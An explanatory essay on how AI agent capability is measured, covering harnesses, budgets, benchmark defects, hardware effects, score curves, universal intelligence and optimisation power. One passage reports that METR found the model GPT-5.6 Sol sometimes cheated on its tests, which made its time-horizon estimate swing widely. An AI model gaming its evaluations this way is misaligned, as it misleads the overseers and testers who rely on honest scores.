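# Measuring the capability of AI agents

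## What an agent is, and what can vary when it is tested

An AI agent is a computer system that takes many steps in some environment to pursue a goal. It might fix a bug in a codebase, play an unfamiliar game or look for a way into a computer network. Developers, governments and independent testers measure how capable agents are by giving them sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and counting the successes. The count depends on the agent, but also on the budget the testers gave it, the software and machines they ran it on, the tasks they chose and how they marked the results. An agent's capability therefore has no definite measure until all of these conditions are specified.

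The software around a model can change its score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two best scores for a single model released in September 2026. The model scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000, with software that let it carry forward only its own written notes. Without any retraining, it scored 99.9%, at about $19,000, with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories.

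Press reports, including one in TNW, then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's 7.8% came from the setup in which Astra got 62.7%, so the jump in the same setup is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous. Sol's score also depends on the setup. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two changes to the software raise it from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

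### The parts of a test

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. They treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along dimensions such as autonomy and consistency over time. For measurement, the thin definition above is enough, and it has the advantage of covering a chess program as well as a language model. The environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations. In formal work it also returns rewards, which are numbers recording how well the agent is doing.

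An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a harness. The model is the trained network. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and by itself it cannot open a file or run a command. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that turns the model into an agent. It combines the instructions, the descriptions of available tools and the history so far into a text and passes it to the model, which returns more text. If that text contains a command, the harness runs it in the environment, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. This repeats until the work is finished or some limit stops it.

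*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, states this formally. A harness $h$ consists of three procedures that determine what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. An agent is the pair $(m, h)$ of a model and a harness. Its score on a task $x$ is a number $R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, computed from $\tau$, the record of the run. By this definition, the ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra cover two agents, because the same model ran with two harnesses. Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models, while *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites figures that suggest the opposite.

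A task is a single test with a defined starting point and criterion of success. Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark of work at a computer's command line. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, each task in the benchmark is a folder containing a written instruction, a sealed-off virtual computer to work in, and a script that tests the result. The script has to check the actual outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

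A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks solved, sometimes with partial credit. Because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, testers also have to choose how to count repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³), and at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. The lower figure matters to a company that wants a reliable customer-service agent, while the higher one matters to a mathematician who needs only one valid proof and can check it.

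Elicitation is the effort testers make to get an agent's best performance, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts and sometimes further training. This effort matters, according to METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, because many people will try to get more out of a model once it is in wide use, and it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass a model off as incapable by tuning it to fail the specific test while it keeps most of its underlying ability. A poor score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks the ability.

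### Budgets, tasks and marking

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a system performs, in training or while working on a task. It is not the speed of the hardware. Test-time compute is the part an agent uses while working on the task. Most tests cap it, and testers often measure it in tokens because tokens are easy to count.

The cap on tokens can greatly affect the result. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the longest hacking tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled human would take. For one recent model, the limit was around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million.

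A larger token budget does not always raise scores much, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also largely from AISI, tested leading models on several benchmarks at budgets far above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. So nobody can tell whether a score understates an agent's capability without testing the agent on that benchmark at a higher budget.

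Scores also depend on the task set, which sometimes contains errors. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order), so the defects had affected the scores more than the comparisons between agents.

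The way attempts are scored can also change the result substantially. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated when tested. From the same runs on the same tasks, the estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust, and the uncertainty range for the lowest alone is 5 to 40 hours.

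### The program, its operations and the machine

People who talk about "more powerful AI" often fail to distinguish three things that can change separately: the program, meaning the model and the code of its harness; the operations the program executes in a given run; and the hardware, which executes those operations at some speed and price. If a run is moved to chips that are twice as fast and nothing else changes, the same program performs the same operations and reaches the same answer in half the time. The agent has not become better at any task, although its owner may well be able to do more with it.

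Hardware affects scores when a test limits resources such as time or memory. If the deadline is set in minutes, faster chips can complete more operations before it. Memory has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks, and varied only the memory and processing power of the test machines. The score rose by 6 points between the tightest and the most generous setting.

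Up to about three times the recommended resources, the additional resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway, and the score stayed within noise. Beyond that point, agents began to solve tasks they could not have solved before, because they could install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. On one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and on a small machine they run out of memory before starting on the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and succeed. Which approach looks more capable therefore depends on the size of the machine. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only about 1.5 points.

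None of the usual units perfectly separates the program from the hardware. A token takes more operations in a large model than in a small one. A dollar figure depends on the program's efficiency, the chips' efficiency and the seller's margin. Testers also cannot simply set the amount spent. Under ARC Prize's standard software, Astra cost about $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting and almost $50,000 with reasoning switched off, where it scored much lower. The choice of company to run a model can also affect results. Epoch AI, in an essay on why benchmarking is hard, describes providers that returned cut-off or empty answers, which then counted as failures.

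### The score curve

If an agent's score depends on how much money, time or how many tokens it may use, it is natural to measure how the score varies over the whole range of that expenditure. In a note on metrics of agent capability, METR writes this relation as $s_A(x)$, the score of agent A as a function of its expenditure $x$. This function is the score curve.

| Budget | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
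|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| Agent B | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Agent A scores higher with a budget of $1 or $10, and Agent B scores higher at $100 and above. A tester who fixes the budget at $10 will report that A is better, a tester who fixes it at $100 will report that B is better, and both will have measured correctly. If the scores change evenly between the tested budgets, the two agents score the same at about $20.

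Each budget in the table is ten times the previous one, and published score curves usually plot spending on the same kind of scale. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* cautions that such charts can make progress look better than it is. For example, Agent B gains 20 points per column, but the first 20 points cost an extra $9 and the last 20 cost an extra $900.

Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper for both agents, so that $10 buys what $100 used to buy. At $10, agent A now scores 48% and agent B scores 60%. B has overtaken A at that budget, although neither program has changed. If the testers had plotted the scores against operations instead of dollars, the curves would not have moved.

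Testers can trace a score curve from long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did, by noting how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best result. But METR's note mentions that an agent may work differently when it expects a small budget than when it expects a large one, so the first dollar of a $1,000 run may not be equivalent to a $1 run.

### Why leave the hardware out

Forecasters want a measure that does not depend on hardware because otherwise the trend they extrapolate can be partly an artifact of the test. In AISI's data on hacking tasks, the trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. Anyone comparing one generation of models with the next has the same problem if the newer one also got a larger budget. Regulators have often used training compute as a stand-in for capability, but a developer can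 make up for some missing training by using more compute at run time. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that offsetting each tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 25 times more compute when the model runs, which makes such rules less reliable but not useless. Buyers and governments may also want to know whether an improvement came from better software or from more machines.

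There are six main proposals for what to measure.

- An agent is capable to the extent that it succeeds on average over all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more.
- Capability is the power to steer outcomes, so one should ask how improbable an equally good outcome would have been without the agent, and divide by the resources it used.
- What matters is how efficiently an agent learns tasks it has not met before, which is the idea behind ARC-AGI-3.
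- The length of human work that an agent can complete gives a scale in hours, as in METR's time horizon.
- Scores on many benchmarks reflect one underlying ability, which statisticians can infer from the pattern, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index from each model's highest score on each benchmark.
- Capability is the score curve itself, and any single number is a summary of it.

Proponents of agent tests disagree on three questions. The first is which resource to hold equal when comparing two agents, since the winner can depend on whether it is tokens, operations, time or money. The second is how to compare agents that are built differently, since a harness that suits one model may make another perform worse. The third is how well success in a test predicts what an agent will achieve in real work.

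## Capability as average success over all possible environments

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed a definition of intelligence for any agent, whether human, animal or machine. After comparing many existing definitions, Legg and Hutter settled on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula. Nobody can compute the formula's value exactly, but it matters for practical testing because it includes a general rule for how much each task counts, which anyone who averages an agent's scores over many tasks has to decide.

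### From a sentence to a formula

One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many coins will land heads, and it earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, its best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern of actions, observations and rewards.

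The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with a weight for each environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. $E$ is the set of all environments $\mu$ that a computer program could simulate, including those with random events, and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$.

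Capping total reward avoids having to choose when to compare agents. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 per turn and then earns 1.0 per turn. The quick agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000, so any fixed cut-off would favour one of them. With the cap, rewards must eventually tail off, and each environment has its own balance between early and late reward.

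$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the definition also needs a fixed, idealised computer to run the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

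The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent agent should make the simpler guess, and that a measure of intelligence should therefore reward it, on average, for doing so.

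*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The need for unequal weights does not by itself show that simple environments should get larger weights. Complexity is also different from difficulty. An environment with intricate observations is complex, but it is trivially easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

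The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. This is by design, since Legg and Hutter derived their formula from AIXI's equations. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K}$. After every turn, it updates these probabilities to fit what it has observed, considers all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ in every case.

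An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails at everything else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would score, but suggest they might not be far above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

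### Why hardware drops out, and at what cost

The formula depends only on the environment and the agent's choice of actions. The two take turns, so the measure counts turns rather than seconds, and the agent can take as long as it needs on each turn. A faster chip therefore doesn't change the score if the agent's actions stay the same.

The measure ignores how many operations an agent performs, as well as the hardware it runs on. Two chess programs that always choose the same moves get the same score, even if one uses a thousand operations per move and the other a trillion. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that this would hold even if one agent needed infinitely more computation and so never acted.

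*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent can score almost as well as AIXI by looking up its actions in a table, on a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. The table lists what AIXI would do in each possible situation during its first $k$ turns. If $k$ is large enough, the agent's score gets as close to AIXI's as one likes, whatever the agent does afterwards. But if ten different observations could arrive at each turn, a table for 100 turns would need about $10^{100}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

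Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They argue that a definition of intelligence does not need to mention limits on computing if those limits are a basic fact about the world, and that if they are not, it would be odd to deny that some vastly powerful future machine was intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, meaning intelligence per unit of computing, as a separate and important goal for research.

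The rat example is a good argument about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but it is less help in comparing real agents, which always run with limited computing power. A chess program that searches for as long as its clock allows will look further ahead on a faster chip and choose different moves. In Legg and Hutter's terms, it is then a different agent $\pi$ with a different score. So the measure is independent of hardware only for programs whose actions do not depend on how much computing they get, which excludes today's language-model agents.

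Learning efficiency does affect the score, because an agent that needs many turns to learn an environment may miss reward in the meantime. François Chollet later built a different measure around learning efficiency.

### The choice of reference machine

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, X and Y. Two reference machines, M and N, assign the environments different complexities.

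| Environment | Weight on machine M | Weight on machine N | Reward of X | Reward of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 (K = 2) | 1/32 (K = 5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/32 (K = 5) | 1/4 (K = 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/1,024 (K = 10) | 1/1,024 (K = 10) | 0 | 1 |
| **Score on M** | | | **0.25** | **0.157** |
| **Score on N** | | | **0.031** | **0.267** |

On machine M, X scores higher than Y, although it earns nothing in two of the three environments. On machine N, Y's score is more than eight times X's. The agents and their rewards are the same in both cases, and only the language of the environments' programs differs. Legg gave a realistic example in later work with Joel Veness. A reference machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists.

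Kolmogorov complexity is fairly robust to such changes. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length of that program. A few extra bits hardly matter for a string whose complexity is a million bits, but $K$ is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8. M and N differ by just this much for environments 1 and 2. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machines were simple.

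Leike and Hutter proved that there is no such guarantee. For any version of AIXI, they define an environment that never gives any reward after that version's first action and always gives full reward after any other first action. If the reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 while agents that start differently score close to 1. They also show that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on a suitable machine.

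These machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. One idea is to allow only machines that can simulate some standard machine with a short translation program. But Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy as long as the policy's expected reward is more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. For $\varepsilon$ = 1%, their bound on the length of the translation program is only 7 bits. The idea also requires choosing the standard machine, which is the original problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this dependence on the choice of machine with pure prediction, where a poor choice adds only a limited number of errors. An agent that acts on a bad prior, however, may never try the action that would have corrected it.

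Another of Leike and Hutter's theorems shows that whenever an agent does better than a rival in one computable environment, it does worse in another, because one can always define an environment that rewards whatever the rival does differently. Which of two agents scores higher over the full set of environments therefore always depends on the weights. In practice, choosing a reference machine plays the same role as choosing the tasks for a benchmark.

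### The weight of simple environments

In the example, Y's perfect result in environment 3 contributes less than 1% of its score on either machine. Alexander (2019) raises this as a general objection in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. He does not derive the figure of 100, and the real cut-off depends on the reference machine. But the weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so the environments beyond some level of complexity must together count for very little.

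This is a serious problem for comparing modern agents. An environment that contains a large codebase with a subtle bug would take a very long program to describe, so its weight would be practically zero. An agent's skill at fixing the bug would therefore add almost nothing to its score.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also notes that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a good deal of knowledge about it, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) suggests taking such knowledge into account by measuring an environment's complexity given some body of background knowledge $D$, such as Wikipedia, replacing $K(\mu)$ with $K(\mu \mid D)$. Environments that resemble the human world then become simpler and count for more. This seems the right direction for a practical measure,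 but testers can no longer claim that it is free of human bias, and they have to justify their choice of $D$.

### The Algorithmic IQ test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that runs on an ordinary computer. They avoid computing $K$ by drawing programs at random, one bit at a time. A program of length $\ell$ is drawn with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. The agent's score is its average reward over the sampled programs.

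Legg and Veness use BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine, and add a ninth symbol that writes a random value. In each turn, the agent's action goes onto the program's input, the program runs, and the first two symbols of its output become the reward and the observation. Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a turn. About 90% of programs remain. They also run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

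They tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that learns to predict its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

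With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked in the order of this list, with MC-AIXI best. In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI was no longer best because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. Changing the number of symbols on the tape, or the order of reward and observation, gave qualitatively the same results.

Those variations are some evidence against the worst fears about reference machines, though Legg and Veness say that all of them are small changes to one machine. The main check on the test's validity is also rather weak. The agents the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, but all the agents tested were simple learning algorithms whose order was easy to guess.

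Their data also bear on Alexander's objection. Simple environments dominate less in this test than the formula might suggest, because each long program is rare, but there are very many of them. Almost 40% of the usable programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found those with fewer than 5 uninteresting. But a significant share had 20 symbols or more, and by 30 symbols many of the environments looked incomprehensible to them, though long random programs are still far from realistic work.

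In another experiment, Legg and Veness varied how many futures MC-AIXI simulated before each action. More simulation consistently raised its AIQ. The code was the same throughout, so an AIQ score, like a benchmark score, depends on the agent's compute budget.

### Speed priors and time limits

Legg and Hutter had already suggested replacing $K$ with a measure of complexity that computers can calculate. One candidate is Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which gives more weight to environments that are quick to compute. Another is Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. By this measure, an environment with a 5-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 5 + 10 = 15, so its weight falls from 1/32 to 1/32,768.

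This makes the measure computable in principle, though it can still require a lot of computation. The C-Test, an earlier test that involves completing letter sequences, uses Levin complexity, and according to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than 2 trillion program runs. The change also penalises only slow environments and doesn't limit how long an agent can take to choose an action.

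Schaul and colleagues also limit the agent's time. The agent gets a fixed budget for each environment and divides it between a learning phase and an evaluation phase, deciding for itself when to switch. Only rewards from the evaluation phase count. An agent that needs thousands of practice runs can then compete under the same budget with one that reasons about the problem instead. So that the result doesn't depend on the hardware, they suggest measuring the budget in units such as processor instructions rather than seconds. They prefer a fixed budget to dividing reward by resources used, because an agent could get a high ratio by acting randomly at very high speed.

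Such a limit distinguishes between the two chess programs above, since the one that needs a trillion operations per move would exceed it. It does not exclude the giant look-up table, because finding an entry takes few operations however large the table is. Only a limit on memory would do that, and Schaul and colleagues limit only time. A single fixed budget also gives only one point on each agent's score curve.

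### The anytime test

Another practical difficulty is how long a test should run. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still get a usable estimate. According to the anYnt project's web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the test should converge quickly on the subject's level and become more accurate the longer it runs. The project's eventual aim is to measure apes, humans and machines on one scale.

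Stopping early reduces the computation an estimate needs, but the estimate is only as meaningful as the environments it is based on. Legg and Veness describe an interactive test that Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave to people and machines. Its environments had only 3, 6 or 9 states, with random connections between them. The humans did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments consisted of simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, the test was fair in that it favoured no human culture, but it left out most of the abilities that make people more capable than simple Q-learning.

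### Letting environments vote

Alexander avoids numerical weights and only compares agents in pairs. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earned more reward in it. He ignores the margin because multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 would widen it without meaningfully changing the test.

He then uses an ultrafilter to determine which groups of environments can decide the election. An ultrafilter divides all sets of environments into winning and losing ones, under a few conditions. Either a set or the set of all remaining environments wins, but never both. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, and so does the overlap of two winning sets. The last condition keeps the rankings consistent. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C on their overlap, which is also a winning set.

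An ultrafilter is called free if no single environment can decide the election, in which case no finite group of environments can decide it either. Simple environments therefore cannot dominate, because only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit, such as 100 bits. But agents that behave identically still tie, however much computation they use, and different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander considers this variety an advantage, since different ultrafilters might capture different kinds of intelligence.

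The method is no use for actual testing, as Alexander acknowledges. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can give a concrete example of one. Every benchmark that anyone can run has a finite number of tasks, and with a finite number of environments there are no free ultrafilters, so a single environment always decides the result. In the three-environment example, X wins if that environment is number 1, and Y wins if it is number 2 or 3.

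## Capability as steering outcomes, per unit of resource

Legg and Hutter's formula averages an agent's reward over all environments and ignores how much computing the agent needs. In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute now called MIRI, proposed a measure that starts from a single result and counts resources. He suggested measuring how improbable an equally good outcome would be by chance, then dividing by the resources the agent used. Improbability can be expressed in the same unit for any task. Dividing by resources is meant to turn a measure of power into a measure of intelligence, but it fails even for very simple agents.

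### Optimisation power

To calculate an agent's optimisation power, one ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and takes the share that rank at least as high as the outcome $x$ it achieved. The optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that share, in bits:

$$\text{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}$$

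Suppose a program has to choose one of 1,024 antenna designs. If it chooses the best one, its optimisation power is 10 bits, because 1,024 is $2^{10}$. If it chooses the 16th best, 16 of the 1,024 designs are at least as good, or 1 in 64, which gives 6 bits. The worst design gives 0 bits. An outcome that is one in a million gives about 20 bits.

Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would give a working vehicle. The Corolla's designers exerted an enormous number of bits of optimization to get a car that good, even though it is not the best possible car.

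One can rarely list and count real outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, uses the probability that an outcome as good as the agent's would occur by default, for instance if the agent did nothing. Two bits then mean that the default chance of doing that well was one in four. If an action has uncertain results, its optimisation power is the average over the possible results.

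The measure also requires knowing what the agent wants. In a benchmark, the testers set the goal. Elsewhere, as the economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on *Optimization*, almost any behaviour could count as the successful pursuit of some preference. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's answer is that assuming a preference is justified only if it helps predict what happens next. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) later defined a formal measure of how goal-directed a system is, for either a known goal or a class of possible goals. Goal-directedness is different from capability, though, because a system can pursue a goal consistently and still achieve little.

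### From power to intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he explains the two adjectives with examples. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Chess computers such as Deep Blue are powerful optimisers, but only in a single domain. Natural selection works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it is extremely inefficient. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky guesses that human engineers would far surpass biology if they had 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments.

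Efficiency is the amount of steering achieved, in bits, divided by the resources used. Random search, which tries options at random and keeps the best, is an easy test case. After $n$ tries, the best option typically lies in about the top $1/n$ of all options, so random search achieves about $\log_2 n$ bits.

| Tries | Bits achieved | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.01 |
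| 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.00002 |

The program is the same in every row, but its bits per try fall by a factor of about 13,000. Suppose a cleverer agent learns from each attempt and reaches 20 bits after 1,024 tries, or about 0.02 bits per try. Random search gets almost 13 times as many bits per try if it stops after 16 tries, but only half as many if it also continues to 1,024. Which agent looks more intelligent therefore depends on when each one stops, and the easiest way to get a high ratio is to stop early.

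The problem affects not only random search but any agent that gets less out of each additional unit of computing. Yudkowsky (2013) describes an argument, which he doesn't endorse, that returns on most interesting tasks in computer science grow only as $\log(w)$, where $w$ is the amount of work.

Yudkowsky soon conceded that the division was "handwaving". In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, he compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thinks the second mind is probably much better designed. His intuition is plausible because random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to reach 80 bits as to reach 40.

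He wanted to rank minds by how well they perform with the same resources. He accepted that this might give only a partial ordering, in which some pairs have no winner, such as two agents whose score curves cross.

Hanson had suggested using production functions, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. Yudkowsky replied that economists combine different inputs using market prices, which relies on the judgment of traders, whose own intelligence is then part of the question. He also doubted that one could add up unique outputs such as essays or designs. These are good objections to reducing everything to a single price. But if only one input varies, such as the number of operations, a production function is a curve of score against that input and requires no prices.

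### Goertzel's version

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar proposal, but based it on universal intelligence. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as how well an agent achieves goals, averaged over goals and environments. The weights come from probability distributions over both, which can reflect the world that humans and practical AI systems face. His "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" normalises this achievement by the computation used.

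Goertzel also proposes a measure of how general a system is, which would distinguish a broad intelligence from a narrow one like Deep Blue. This fills a gap in Yudkowsky's definition, which gives no formula for combining results from different domains. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) presents both men's definitions of general intelligence.

If normalising means dividing goal achievement by computation, the measure still rewards agents for stopping early. An agent that achieves half of its goals with one unit of computation scores 0.5. If it could achieve all of them with ten units, continuing would lower its score to 0.1. Goal achievement cannot rise above 100%, so past some point more computation always lowers the score.

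### How to count outcomes

The number of bits depends on what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a program. If the possible outcomes are "the tests pass" and "the tests fail", success is worth 1 bit. If the outcomes are all the possible texts of the file, almost none of which would run, the same fix may be worth thousands of bits.

Using default probabilities avoids this arbitrary counting but requires choosing a default. The chance that the bug disappears if nobody touches the file is close to zero, while the chance that an average programmer fixes it may be 50%. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the correct default is practically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so a measure of how much an agent achieved by getting one has to account for where the agent was.

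Another commenter defends the dependence on a default by interpreting Yudkowsky's figure as a measure of how surprising a result would be to someone who believed no optimiser was at work. This interpretation is coherent, but because surprise always depends on prior beliefs, two testers with different beliefs will report different numbers for the same agent. They can still compare agents if they agree on a default, much as benchmark testers have to agree on a task set.

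### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, the co-author of universal intelligence, objected to the measure in the comments on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit if no structure helps the search.

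A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* compared two tasks. The first is to output 10 million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings out of $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output 10 million binary digits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though this task takes real skill and a few lines of code solve the first.

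Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. If an agent had to guess whole strings and learned only whether each was right, the uniform string would be harder to find. He separated the difficulty of a task, which depends on who attempts it, from the optimisation power in the result. Once Deep Blue existed, its programmers could win a game by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to steer each game to a win. Legg still objected that Yudkowsky had introduced the measure to quantify the power of a mind, yet it could give a very simple program a massive score.

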